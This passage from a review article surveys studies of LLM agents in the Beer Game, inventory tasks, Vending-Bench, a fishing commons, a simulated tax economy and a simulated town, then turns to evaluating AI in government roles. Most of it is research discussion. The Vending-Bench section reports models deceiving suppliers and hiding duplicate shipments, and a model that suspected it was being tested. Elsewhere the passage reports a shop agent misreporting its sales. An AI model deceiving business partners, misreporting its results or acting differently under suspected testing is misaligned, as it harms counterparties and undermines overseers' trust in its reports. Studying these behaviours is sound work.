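and each stage adds at least 2σ² of its own, because an agent that orders one case too many this week has to order one too few later. With θ = 3, λ = 0.2 and σ² = 1, Γ is 2.6. The variance is then at least 2 at the retailer, 7.2 at the wholesaler, 20.7 at the distributor and 55.9 at the factory. The stages in this model count everything they have on order, so agents could produce the effect without making the mistake that Sterman found in people. The model is only a rough guide, since it allows negative orders and assumes that errors in different weeks are unrelated.

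### Attempts to make the agents steadier

Long and colleagues asked Qwen-3 4B for each order 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer. The runs still differed widely, though voting should have removed the inconsistency if it were only noise in the model's answers. Using the median answer gave similar results. They conclude that the model lacks a sound ordering policy, for example because it overreacts to backlogs or neglects stock in transit. But a bad policy alone can't explain the differences, because applied consistently it would produce the same bad run every time. The model is probably also close to undecided in many situations. If it answers 8 cases 40 percent of the time and 12 cases 38 percent of the time, a vote of 100 will pick 12 about two times in five. From then on the runs have different stocks, and the delays magnify the difference.

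Three simple changes had very different effects on average costs in the 20-week game:

| Change | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen-3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget limit | −39 percent | −25 percent | −41 percent | −3 percent |
| Telling every agent the current customer demand | −38 percent | −18 percent | −25 percent | −7 percent |
| Rewording the objective | −44 percent | +22 percent | −15 percent | +70 percent |

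The budget limit stops an agent that has run out of beer from placing a huge order. In the 25-week game, it barely changed how Qwen-3 4B had to work, but it lowered the average cost by 22 percent and the worst cost by 45 percent, and it cut the variation from 26 to 12 percent. However, the researchers set the limit at twice the total customer demand, which a real manager doesn't know in advance. A limit set too low would prevent an agent from responding to a real surge in demand.

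Giving GPT-4o mini a five-week history of demand and an analysis of the demand's volatility reduced its costs by 69 percent, but the more advanced models did worse with this information than with the current week's demand alone.

Long and colleagues reworded the objective, asking agents to minimise a weighted average of backlog and holding costs instead of total costs. Their figures contradict their claim that this had a negligible effect on advanced models. The increase for GPT-5 mini could be chance, given how much its runs vary, but the 70 percent increase for Qwen-3 4B is much too large for that. Someone could make this change to an agent's instructions without expecting it to affect the agent's behaviour.

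Further training worked best. Qwen-3 4B played groups of games with random demand, and was then adjusted to make the decisions from cheaper games more likely and those from more expensive games less likely. The same model played all four roles, so it learned from every stage. On the standard 25-week game, its average cost fell from $1,585 to $952, and the variation in its cost fell from 26 to 13 percent. The cost of its worst run fell from $2,847 to $1,353, which was lower than that of the best of the six student groups.

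Training a separate model for each role, on that role's costs alone, made the team perform worse than it had without training. The version that worked best used one model shared across roles. Long and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback about the whole system. But the best version also rewarded each decision according to the later costs of the agent that made it, so the shared model may be what helped.

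This is good evidence that training can produce dependable control in one well-defined game. The researchers tested the trained model only on the standard demand pattern, which has a single modest rise, so the results don't show how it would cope with a brewery strike or a lost shipment.

### Whether the agents neglect the supply line

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents make the same mistake as people, which can't be determined from costs alone. The agents played a 20-week Beer Game in which customer demand varied randomly between 0 and 8 cases around a constant average. Each team of four agents played the game 32 times.

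| Team of four | Total cost | Total cost with shared inventory data | Median variance of orders without sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 751 | 585 | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 487 | 407 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 642 | 586 | 23.1 |
| GPT-5 | 567 | 412 | 13.9 |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, had lower costs, but every team showed the bullwhip effect. Customer demand of this kind has a variance of about 6.7, and a player who passed on each order unchanged would place orders with the same variance. GPT-5's median order variance was about twice that.

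Jiang and colleagues then estimated how agents' orders depended on their stock and on their supply line, the goods they had ordered but not yet received. In every team, the agents gave too little weight to the supply line. The researchers report that this neglect was statistically significant but don't report its size, so we can't tell whether GPT-5 neglects the supply line more or less than the players in Sterman's games. Two programs that had learned the game by trial and error, without any text, showed the same neglect, so the models' neglect need not have come from human writing. A fixed rule that tracked demand did not show it.

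On average, the agents' orders were far less erratic than people's. The average variance was between 29 and 58 for the agents, against 1,148 and 8,434 in two groups of human teams. The human medians were only 30.9 and 20.5, though, so a few extreme teams account for most of the gap. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) similarly found that when older models imitated the participants in nine operations experiments, they usually reproduced the direction of an effect but not the spread of people's answers. An agent can therefore share a typical human bias and still fail in different ways, or at different rates, than people do.

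When Jiang and colleagues gave a reasoning model the role of wholesaler, distributor or factory among three simpler agents, that model's own costs fell but the costs of the whole chain rose. They call this self-interested behaviour, but the agents had instructions to minimise costs and decide solely from their own local situation, so they may only have been doing what the researchers asked.

Telling agents to be careful can also make a supply chain less stable. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) told agents to be risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking. The risk-averse teams produced the largest swings, because each agent ordered extra to avoid running out and its supplier treated the extra orders as higher demand. The risk-neutral teams were the steadiest.

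*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five older models on the Beer Game and four other inventory tasks. All five showed the bullwhip effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the best at a task with a single order and no later consequences, but it had the largest swings and the highest costs in the Beer Game. GPT-4o had the second-lowest costs in the Beer Game, where delivery times were fixed, but the highest costs in a task where a single agent reordered stock with random delivery times. The models' ranking thus depended on the task, as people's ranking often did in different microworlds.

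Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each order was from the best one, calculated in hindsight. They argue that this distance separates models better than results do, since GPT-4.1 and Qwen-2.5-72B ran out of stock about equally often but had distances of 467 and 608. However, average cost is also a result, and it differs even more between the two models (332 and 649). Like the optimum for the Tailorshop, the best order in hindsight depends on information that no agent could have had.

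Findings conflict on whether it helps agents to see each other's stocks. Jiang and colleagues found that shared data reduced costs and swings for every team, and Zhao and colleagues also found smaller swings. Long and colleagues report that data on inventory and stock in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. The instructions may explain part of the conflict. Jiang and colleagues also asked the agents to use the shared data for "globally optimal decisions", so the improvement may have come from the new goal.

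Smaller swings in orders don't always mean better control. A factory that orders the same amount every week has a bullwhip ratio of zero, even if its customers' orders are going unfilled. In *AIM-Bench*, GPT-4o's ratio fell almost to zero with shared information because the model copied its partners.

In all these games, one agent's mistake affects the other agents, which makes it hard to identify who went wrong. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) avoids this by giving an LLM one role and running the other three by fixed rules. A task with a single decision maker also avoids the problem.

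### Agents against simple rules

*Do LLM-based AI agents missteer accumulation processes like humans?*, a pilot study from the 2026 System Dynamics Conference, used a task in which a production manager sets the input to a two-stock process once a day for 25 days and tries to make the output match a target. ChatGPT agents did better than people, but both did poorly compared with a simple heuristic based on Little's law. Under Little's law, the amount of work in a process equals the rate at which work leaves it multiplied by the time each item spends inside. If the target is 100 parts a day and each part takes four days, the factory needs 400 parts in process. A manager who has 250 should add the missing 150 once and then return to 100 a day. Continuing to raise the input until the output responds would add too many parts.

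The pilot is only a first indication of how agents compare with the heuristic, but much larger studies also show that beating people and beating a rule are different achievements. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, compared LLMs with a standard rule on 1,320 ordering problems, some based on real sales. The rule is a capped base-stock policy:

Order = min{b, max(0, S − I − Q)}

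I is the stock on hand, Q is everything on order, S is the target for their total, and b is the largest order the rule allows. The rule is designed to count the whole supply line, so with a target of 60, 10 items in stock and 45 on order, it orders 5.

Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.494 when it chose the orders itself, and the rule scored 0.445 (higher is better). Gemini was better at noticing that demand had shifted or that a shipment had gone missing, which the rule cannot detect. The rule was better when deliveries took a long but fixed time, where LLMs sometimes lost track of what they had ordered or mistook random variation for a change in demand. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) similarly found that the cost advantage of its system, which leaves the calculation to a formal solver, grew from 26.8 percent with one-day deliveries to 33.8 percent with seven-day deliveries.

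Gemini did best, at 0.538, when it received the rule's recommendation and could override it. This combination barely helped GPT-5 mini, which scored 0.460 alone and 0.461 with the rule's advice (*SabreAgent*, 2026).

Baek and colleagues also had 69 people work with the AI on three of the problems. The AI scored 0.482 by itself. The score was 0.534 when a person read the AI's recommendation and reasoning and made the final decision on each order, and 0.464 when the AI decided and the person could only give guidance every four periods.

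*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested the most capable models in these studies, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5, on ordering stock for a simulated electronics importer over 26 weeks. Hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, developed during that time. Each week the agent saw noisy signs of these problems, wrote down what it thought was happening, and placed an order. The score compares the agent's costs with those of two reference policies. A base-stock rule that ignores the warning signs scores 0. Aploicy that calculates the probability of each problem from the same signs the agent sees, then tries out possible orders on about 200 simulated futures, scores 1. If the rule costs $10,000 and the second policy $6,000, an agent that spends $7,520 scores 0.62 and one that spends $10,920 scores −0.23.

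Those were the highest and lowest scores among the four models, two of which did worse than the rule. Yet each model correctly named 84 to 88 percent of the hidden problems, usually within a week. The comparison even favoured agents that could read the signs, because Deb and Krishnan had discarded situations where reading them made little difference to costs.

The agents had trouble acting on what they knew. In scenarios with long port congestion, 34 to 43 percent of the weeks in which an agent had correctly identified a problem still ended with empty shelves. Some of these shortages may have been unavoidable, but stopping orders until a port clears is a tempting and costly mistake, because goods ordered during the congestion arrive just as it ends. The two lowest-scoring models ran out least often in such weeks but spent too much on preventing shortages. Sending 20 units by air instead of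 by sea costs an extra $220, which is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 11 missed sales at $20 each.

The newer models played each of the 50 situations only once, so this test doesn't show how consistent they are. It does show that an agent's correct explanation of a problem is weak evidence that it will respond well. The upper reference policy knew the exact probabilities behind the simulation, while the agents had only a description in words. That advantage can't explain why the agents failed to beat the simple rule.

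Running a shop adds more products and more ways to fail. In *RetailBench* (2026), agents managing a simulated store made some sensible decisions but didn't follow them up consistently once delayed results came in. *KiranaBench* (2026) describes models that kept ordering for a small neighbourhood shop until they had spent their cash on goods that spoiled before anyone bought them. In several runs, the shop eventually couldn't pay a bill. A scripted shopkeeper that restocked to a plan kept both cash and stock roughly level. One model, LFM2.5, also reported the wrong sales figure on 27 percent of days, so an owner who relied on its reports would have had trouble noticing what was happening.

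A model can also write an ordering rule once instead of choosing an order every week. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) tests this approach against established rules whose settings the researchers tuned for each problem. Code without random steps always places the same order in the same situation, so it removes the decision-driven variation that voting could not. An examiner can also run it thousands of times before anyone relies on it. But if the target in the code is wrong, the rule will repeat the mistake every week. It will also keep counting a lost shipment as stock on the way unless the code handles that case.

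## LLM agents in simulated towns, economies and shared resources

Ordering beer or electronics is a narrower job than being mayor of Lohhausen. Researchers have also put LLM agents into simulated businesses, fisheries, towns and national economies. In many of these studies no one is in charge of the whole system, although the titles often suggest that an AI is.

| Design | What the agents do | What a bad result shows |
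|---|---|---|
| Governing | One agent makes the decisions for a whole business or economy | That agent may have governed badly |
| Sharing | Several agents draw on one resource | The group failed to restrain or organise itself |
| Populating | Many agents each work, shop and save for themselves | Nothing about governing, because no agent had that job |

Only the governing role resembles that of the mayor in the Lohhausen studies, where researchers could look for the cause of a financial collapse in one person's decisions. But a town of 100 agents can stagnate even if each agent looks after itself reasonably well.

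### A year in charge of a business

Tests that put a single agent in charge mostly use shops. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several in which an agent runs online stores, a supermarket or a vending machine and is scored mainly on how much money it makes. In *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio*, Kant (2025) argues for a richer setting, a game about building automated factories, because an examiner can change the goal or break something halfway through and see whether the agent adapts. The paper is a proposal and reports no results from agents.

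This line of tests began with *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. The shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent acted as if its orders had arrived when they were still on the way, and it couldn't stock the machine. It then emailed executives about a "critical system failure", declared the business closed, and complained when the daily fee continued. The agent counted goods on the way as already delivered, whereas people in the Beer Game forget about them. This was a single run of a model that is now old.

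Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the task to a simulated year. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock and sets prices. Suppliers may cheat or deliver late, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs. The table combines the leaderboard with three later results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

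| Model | Average final balance in dollars | Margin on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15,515 | ± 1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 14,428 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11,182 | ± 2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10,937 | ± 1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10,537 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9,619 | ± 1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9,235 | |
| Grok 4.6 | 9,047 | ± 1,604 |

These agents stayed in business for a year and made at least 18 times their starting money, which is far better than closing after 18 days. But the order of neighbouring models means little. Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 are only $245 apart, far less than either model's margin of error. Some of the variation comes from the LLM that writes the suppliers' emails rather than from the agent. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) contrasts this setup with YC-Bench, which simulates a year at a startup with clients that follow fixed rules. YC-Bench runs are repeatable, but the agent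 can't negotiate with suppliers.

It is harder to judge whether $15,515 is a good result. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times as much. But Andon Labs calculated that figure from $206 a day for 302 days, rather than measuring it by having a person run the machine. Like the optimum for the Tailorshop, it may assume knowledge that no player has. A scripted shopkeeper that restocks to a plan, like the one in KiranaBench, would be a more useful reference policy.

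The final balance also doesn't show how the agent earned it. Andon Labs found that all three of the later models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed; GPT-6 Sol, which ranks second by balance, kept goods it had not paid for; and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. None of this lowers the score unless the agent gets caught and loses business.

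A low score can mislead too. Claude Fable 5.2, which is newer than any model in the table, came only twelfth, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The agent suspected that it was in a test and recalled from the benchmark's paper how the simulation models demand. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions. It also placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices. Knowing how the microworld worked didn't make the task routine for this agent, though it might in other cases. It is uncertain whether the suspicion caused the small orders. If it did, the score is weak evidence of how the model would run a business that it believed to be real.

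In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs also has AI systems invent and run real businesses. In December 2026, eight of the ventures it lists had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. New businesses often lose money at first, and finding customers from scratch is a different job from restocking a machine, but simulated profits are no substitute for real results like these.

### A planner that sets taxes

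*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests a task closer to governing. One LLM agent, the planner, sets income tax rates for a simulated economy of up to 100 workers, who are also LLM agents. Each worker has a fixed skill level and decides how many hours to work. The program divides the tax revenue equally among the workers. Once every "tax year", the planner sees a record of past results and can change each rate by up to 20 percentage points. All the agents use Llama-3.1-8B, which is small and old by current standards.

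The planner tries to maximise this score:

Welfare = sum over all workers of u / z

Here z is a worker's income before tax, and u is the worker's utility, which rises with income after tax and falls with hours worked. Dividing by z gives more weight to people who earn little, but it also means the score can rise when a worker becomes worse off. For example, a worker with a utility of 100 and an income of 50 adds 2 to the score. If their utility falls to 90 and their income to 40, they add 2.25.

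With seven tax brackets, the planner's rates scored 93 percent higher than the actual US federal rates. Karten and colleagues also compared the planner with a benchmark named after the economist Emmanuel Saez, whose formula calculates the best tax rates from how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. For seven brackets, they replaced the formula with a search through nearby rates, which scored 114 percent above the US rates. The benchmark also beat the planner in a simpler economy with three brackets. The paper's summary says the planner improves on the Saez solutions, but these results show the opposite. The benchmark started from the planner's rates, so it shows that the planner missed some easy improvements but doesn't show what an economist would have achieved alone.

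The most useful result for anyone studying delays concerns the length of the tax year.

| Steps in a tax year | Tax years in the run | Welfare as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 39 | 62.3 percent |
| 16 | about 38 | 64.9 percent |
| 64 | about 31 | 84.9 percent |
| 128 | about 47 | 90.0 percent |
| 256 | about 23 | 90.0 percent |

Workers needed up to 120 steps to adjust their hours to new rates, so a planner that chose again after eight steps was judging a policy before most of its effect had appeared. A mayor of Lohhausen who cancels an advertising campaign after a month makes the same mistake. A lack of attempts can't explain the poor result, because the planner with the shortest year had more attempts than the one with the longest. But the researchers chose the length of the year, so the experiment doesn't show whether the planner would have waited long enough on its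 own.

Mistakes are also much easier to recover from in this economy than in a town. Workers' skills never change, nobody saves, and the budget balances every year, so even a disastrous tax leaves no debt. The planner can therefore try one set of rates after another and keep the best. People governing Moro could not experiment this freely, because a few years of bad policy used up the groundwater permanently.

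Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25 percent less utility. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every tax year, and welfare rose and fell with the quality of each new planner's policy. These outcomes are possible, but two runs are too few to tell how often they occur.

### Five agents and one lake

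In GovSim, several LLM agents fish in the same lake and must limit their catch for the fish stock to last. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, also let the agents make laws.

The lake starts with 100 units of fish. After each round's catch, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. Each of the five agents needs 7 units a round, and an agent that can't cover a shortfall from savings starves and leaves the game. A full lake of 100 can supply 50 units a round forever, because the 50 left behind double to 100. If the agents take 60 a round, the lake holds 80 in the second round and 40 in the third, and the third catch empties it. A run ends after 12 rounds or when the fish run out.

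Each round, agents can propose laws written as short computer programs. A law can cap catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or remove an agent from the group. A checker tests each law, the agents vote, and laws that win a majority stay in force. Rehm used three lakes. The abundant lake keeps its capacity of 100. The second lake's capacity falls to 65, which supplies slightly less than five agents need, so they have to save while fish are plentiful. The scarce lake's capacity falls to 56, after which it supplies only 28 units a round, enough for four agents but not five.

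Two variations on the scarce lake change how the agents make laws. In the "thinking" condition, the models reason at length before they propose laws and make decisions. In the "dictator" condition, one agent can pass any law that the checker accepts, without a vote.

The table shows how many runs out of five lasted all 12 rounds without anybody starving. The percentage is the average share of rounds in which the group took more than the lake could replace.

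| Model | Abundant, no laws | Abundant, laws | Scarce, laws | Scarce, thinking | Scarce, dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 (100%) | 4 (47%) | 0 (100%) | 1 (42%) | 0 (100%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 (21%) | 5 (18%) | 1 (45%) | 2 (50%) | 2 (44%) |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 (10%) | 5 (2%) | 0 (54%) | 3 (50%) | 0 (43%) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 (0%) | 5 (0%) | 0 (43%) | 3 (24%) | 0 (43%) |
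| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3 (5%) | 5 (5%) | 0 (38%) | 0 (11%) | 0 (42%) |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 3 (7%) | 5 (35%) | 0 (61%) | 2 (45%) | 4 (32%) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 (23%) | 1 (50%) | 0 (86%) | 0 (10%) | 0 (60%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 (0%) | 0 (2%) | 0 (35%) | 0 (48%) | 0 (25%) |
| All models, out of 40 | 21 (21%) | 30 (20%) | 1 (58%) | 11 (35%) | 6 (49%) |

With five runs in each cell, a difference of one or two runs between models could easily be due to chance. Even the overall benefit of laws on the abundant lake is uncertain. It looks significant on its own (p = 0.035), but not after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.21). On the second lake, two runs in 40 succeeded with laws and two without.

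Some models failed in opposite ways. Without laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished the abundant lake in every round and emptied it after fewer than three rounds on average. Mistral Large 3 never overfished it, but some agents starved in all five runs because they caught too little, even though the lake had fish to spare. Scoring only overuse would rank Mistral Large 3 level with GPT-5.4 Mini, whose agents all survived.

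GPT-5.4 Mini had a perfect record on the abundant lake, but its agents seem to have taken what they needed regardless of what the lake could supply. Their total catch was exactly what five agents would take if each caught 7 units in every round. That worked on the abundant lake. On the second lake, their catch is consistent with the same pattern, and every run without laws ended after eight rounds.

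### What counts as survival

Of the voting and dictator conditions, the thinking condition had the most successes on the scarce lake, but a run counts as a success if nobody starves. Members whom the group removes by law don't count as starving, so a group can succeed by removing those who would otherwise starve. All 11 successful thinking runs had removed members. Based on the published averages, these runs had at most 2.6 agents left on average, although a full lake could feed four. In the dictator condition, Qwen 3.5 122B's four successful runs ended with at most two agents on average.

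In one more variation, Rehm gave the group a shared starting reserve of 100 units that only a law can distribute. The group succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, the same as with thinking, but the outcome for the agents was almost the opposite, with all five still there in ten of the 11 successes.

Rehm attributes much of the failure on the scarce lake to voting, since agents often drafted bills to remove members and then voted those bills down. But of 118 such bills that specified whom to remove, 91 would have removed at least two agents at once. With a full lake, removing one would have been enough, so the voters may have had good reason to reject many of these bills. The dictator condition is also inconclusive. Dictators won six runs and voting groups won one, but the difference could be chance, and dictators also passed fewer laws.

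In a separate experiment that isolates the vote more convincingly, Rehm showed voters the same law in different versions. When the preview named an agent whom the law would remove at once, 8 percent approved it. When the removal would happen only in a later round and the preview named nobody, 55 percent approved it. Two thirds of those who voted on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had not simply overlooked it. The models' willingness to accept a harm therefore depended heavily on whether they saw it as immediate and specific. The wording of a forecast will probably also matter when an agent decides whether to approve other policies with delayed harms.

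### Sharing intentions in Fishbanks

Fishbanks is an older classroom game in which fishing companies compete for the same fish stocks. In *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), 12 LLM agents each ran one company for eight seasons. In the ordinary version, agents told each other what they had decided and why. In the other version, they also said how their decisions would change if conditions changed, for example that they would keep a small fleet if the others did the same. The program combined these statements into shared quotas.

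Over five trials, the second method improved the paper's sustainability index by 25.2 percent and the health of the fish population by 28.9 percent. The companies also avoided the small losses of 2.5 percent they made with ordinary messages. The fish population still collapsed, although Chopra and colleagues describe the result as a win for everyone. With the second method, the index took two seasons longer to fall below the level they consider viable. If they had stopped the game within those two seasons, the method would have looked like a solution.

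All the agents used Claude 3 Haiku, a model from early 2024, so the experiment is better evidence of the value of exchanging conditional promises than of what current agents would do. It also doesn't test how well an agent governs, because no company could set a limit for the others and each was instructed to maximise its own profit.

### A town without a mayor

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) placed 100 LLM agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal. The agents work shifts, buy food, talk to each other and manage their money. Some own businesses and can set prices and wages. The researchers analysed 91 runs, most of them two simulated weeks long, and traced every payment.

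The researchers varied the number of tourists to see where the money went. With 12 times as many tourists, business revenue was 4.6 times as high. Total wages barely differed (1.03 times as high, which could be chance), and owners changed the prices of only about 0.3 percent of the 3,981 items on sale. In a typical run, agents used the price-setting command in about 18 of some 28,000 actions. The researchers also gave 5,000 rupees directly to each of 20 randomly chosen residents, who still held 96.7 percent of the money at the end of the two weeks.

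So the owners could change prices but rarely did, and we can't tell why from the log. They may not have considered raising prices, or may have seen no reason to change a menu that was already bringing in more money. Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when a shift is busy, but they did not test this. Such a reminder would help distinguish agents that overlook an option from agents that reject it.

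The town's other lesson concerns time. Regmi and colleagues compared the agents' ranking by wealth at the start and end of each run.

| Length of run | Runs | Correlation between first and last ranking | Agents who moved to a different fifth of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.964 | 21 percent |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.832 | 45 percent |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.752 | 46 percent |

After two weeks, the distribution of wealth looks unchanged. Wealth is a stock, and the wages flowing into it over two weeks came to about 2,600 rupees per agent, roughly a tenth of what the median agent owned. That is too little to reorder the ranking much, however the agents behave, which explains much of the result. Every 12-week run showed more movement than every two-week run, so that difference is fairly secure. The share of agents who changed fifths hardly rose between weeks 12 and 26, but the 26-week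 figure comes from one run, so it is unclear whether the ranking would keep changing or settle.

The choice of model mattered more than the agents' long-term memory. Replacing Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome in the comparison and lowered median wealth by 23 percent. Removing long-term memory had no detectable effect on the economy, though a test with only six pairs of runs could have missed one.

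The paper's title is a question about how AI agents would "run" a town's economy, but none of these agents had the power to tax, regulate or spend on the town's behalf, or the task of making it prosper. An owner who leaves prices alone during a tourist boom may be a poor business owner or a generous neighbour, but that choice isn't evidence that the agent would manage the town's economy badly.

*SimCity* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) simulates 180 months of an economy in which LLMs play the households, firms, central bank and government. The government sets taxes and decides how to spend the revenue. But the researchers judged the simulation by whether it reproduces known economic patterns, such as higher unemployment when output is low, so even a government that caused a recession would help the simulation pass if the recession was realistic.

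### How the failures compare with human ones

Several of these failures resemble the errors that Dörner and Güss described, but most of the evidence is thin.

| Human error | Closest case among LLM agents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Neglecting the supply line | Agents in the Beer Game gave too little weight to goods on order | One study measured this directly, in four models; others found the swings it can cause |
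| Treating the present state as permanent | GPT-5.4 Mini kept taking the same catch as the lake's capacity fell | One study, five runs per condition |
| Sticking to a method that doesn't work | Residents of the simulated town kept sending invitations to talk, of which about 95 percent failed | One study, two models |
| Trying to escape the task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared its vending business closed | One run of an old model |

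The invitations failed mostly because the program limits how many conversations an agent can join. In one run, the agents received thousands of error messages explaining this limit but kept inviting each other. By contrast, the chocolate team that repeated its sales measures had to work out for itself why the measures had stopped working.

Other failures look different from the human pattern. Human advisers in Tanaland took more measures over time, while the AI owners in Pokhara hardly changed their prices. Inaction isn't peculiar to AI, since the weaker human mayors of Lohhausen also made fewer decisions than the successful ones. But nobody has shown that more active owners would have made the simulated town better off. Fable 5.2's suspicion slightly resembles the behavior of human participants who preferred to debate the purpose of the experiment, though a model may also have read the paper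 that describes its test.

These comparisons can't show whether agents fail more or less often than people. No people took part in the fishery, tax or town experiments, and the human studies used other simulations with other goals. The agents may also have had an easier task in one respect. Advisers in Moro had to ask for the groundwater level, and many didn't. In Rehm's fishery, the program showed agents the lake's state and capacity whenever it prompted them to propose a law. On the second lake, all five agents could have survived by saving early, but in 76 of 80 runs early saving didn't happen or wasn't enough.

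## Designing an evaluation for an AI agent with a governance role

Several governments have given AI systems official titles, some of which suggest more power than the systems have. An evaluation should therefore start with what the system is allowed to do and who can stop it. A minister can ignore a system's bad advice, but if the system controls a pump directly, a bad instruction takes effect immediately.

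### What governments let AI systems do

| Role | What the AI system does | Who can prevent a bad decision |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends what to do | Whoever makes the decision |
| Delegated operation | Acts by itself within limits that people set | Supervisors, if they notice in time |
| Final authority | Makes decisions that nobody can overrule | Nobody |

The United Arab Emirates wants AI both to advise its government and to run some of its operations. In September 2026 its cabinet approved a system of 32 AI assistants that assess policies and laws, make recommendations to ministers and follow up on their decisions (Al Amir, 2026, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*). Under a larger programme, announced in April, the government aims to move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. The prime minister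 promised "autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). By August the slogan was "Human leads, AI enables" (*UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, 2026). In November the government presented its latest step, a platform called FedAI (The National, 2026, *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'*).

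The promise and the slogan are hard to reconcile, and neither specifies which decisions a person must approve. The government will also judge ministers partly by how quickly they adopt the technology, which gives them a reason to deploy an agent before testing is finished. Someone whose career doesn't depend on the result should run the evaluation.

Kazakhstan has come closer to giving an AI system formal authority. Its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has a digital board member called SKAI, which can vote on strategic and financial decisions, according to *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025). Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as one of eight members. If the seven people all vote, SKAI can at most turn a four-to-three majority into a tie. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of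 Kazakhstan, 2025), the official account of SKAI's first meeting, describes SKAI presenting figures on purchases from domestic producers but mentions no vote. It gives 414 contracts with 516 producers for the previous year, which looks like an error. Without a log, an outsider can't tell whether SKAI or a press officer made it.

The title of Albania's AI "minister", Diella, means even less. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that the constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and that a decree made the prime minister responsible for the system. DW found no evidence that Diella made real decisions. The government now wants Diella to support every stage of public procurement. When it published the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, it was only about to start building the new system, and it said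 that people would still make the decisions.

Some AI systems without a title have more direct control. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) describes a plant at Hwaseong, South Korea, where AI runs major treatment processes, including the inlet valves. Busan plans to run its Myeongjang plant autonomously (Busan Metropolitan City, *Mayor Park Heong-joon*, 2026). These may be conventional control systems rather than LLM agents. In *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents*, Han, Ning and colleagues (2025) survey designs for LLM agents in urban planning, transport, environmental management and public safety, and consider the field to be at an early stage.

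No government appears to have given an AI system final authority, so delegated operation is the most demanding role an examiner is likely to evaluate soon.

### A town's water and its budget

Suppose a town wants an LLM agent to manage its water supply and the budget that pays for it. The agent sets the price of water, decides how much to pump, orders pipe repairs and can pay for measurements. The council sets the goals, caps the spending and can overrule any decision. An examiner can list everything the agent may do, which would be impossible for a job like "run the town".

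Two equations with invented numbers describe the core of the problem in yearly steps:

W(t+1) = W(t) + R(t) − U(t) − L(t)

L(t+1) = L(t) + 2 − M(t−1)

The groundwater, W, starts at 600 units. Each year, rain adds 100 units (R), residents use 90 units (U), and the pipes leak L units. L starts at 30 and grows by 2 units a year as the pipes age. M is the leakage that new repairs will remove, and repairs take two years to have an effect.

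If the agent orders no repairs, it saves money every year. After five years, 80 percent of the groundwater is left, but it runs out in the 17th year. The agent could instead follow a simple rule: each year, order enough repairs to bring leakage down to 10 units, allowing for 4 units of new leaks before the repairs take effect and subtracting repairs already under way. With this rule, the agent orders 24 units of repairs in the first year and 2 units in every later year. Leakage falls to 10 by the third year, and the groundwater stays at 558.

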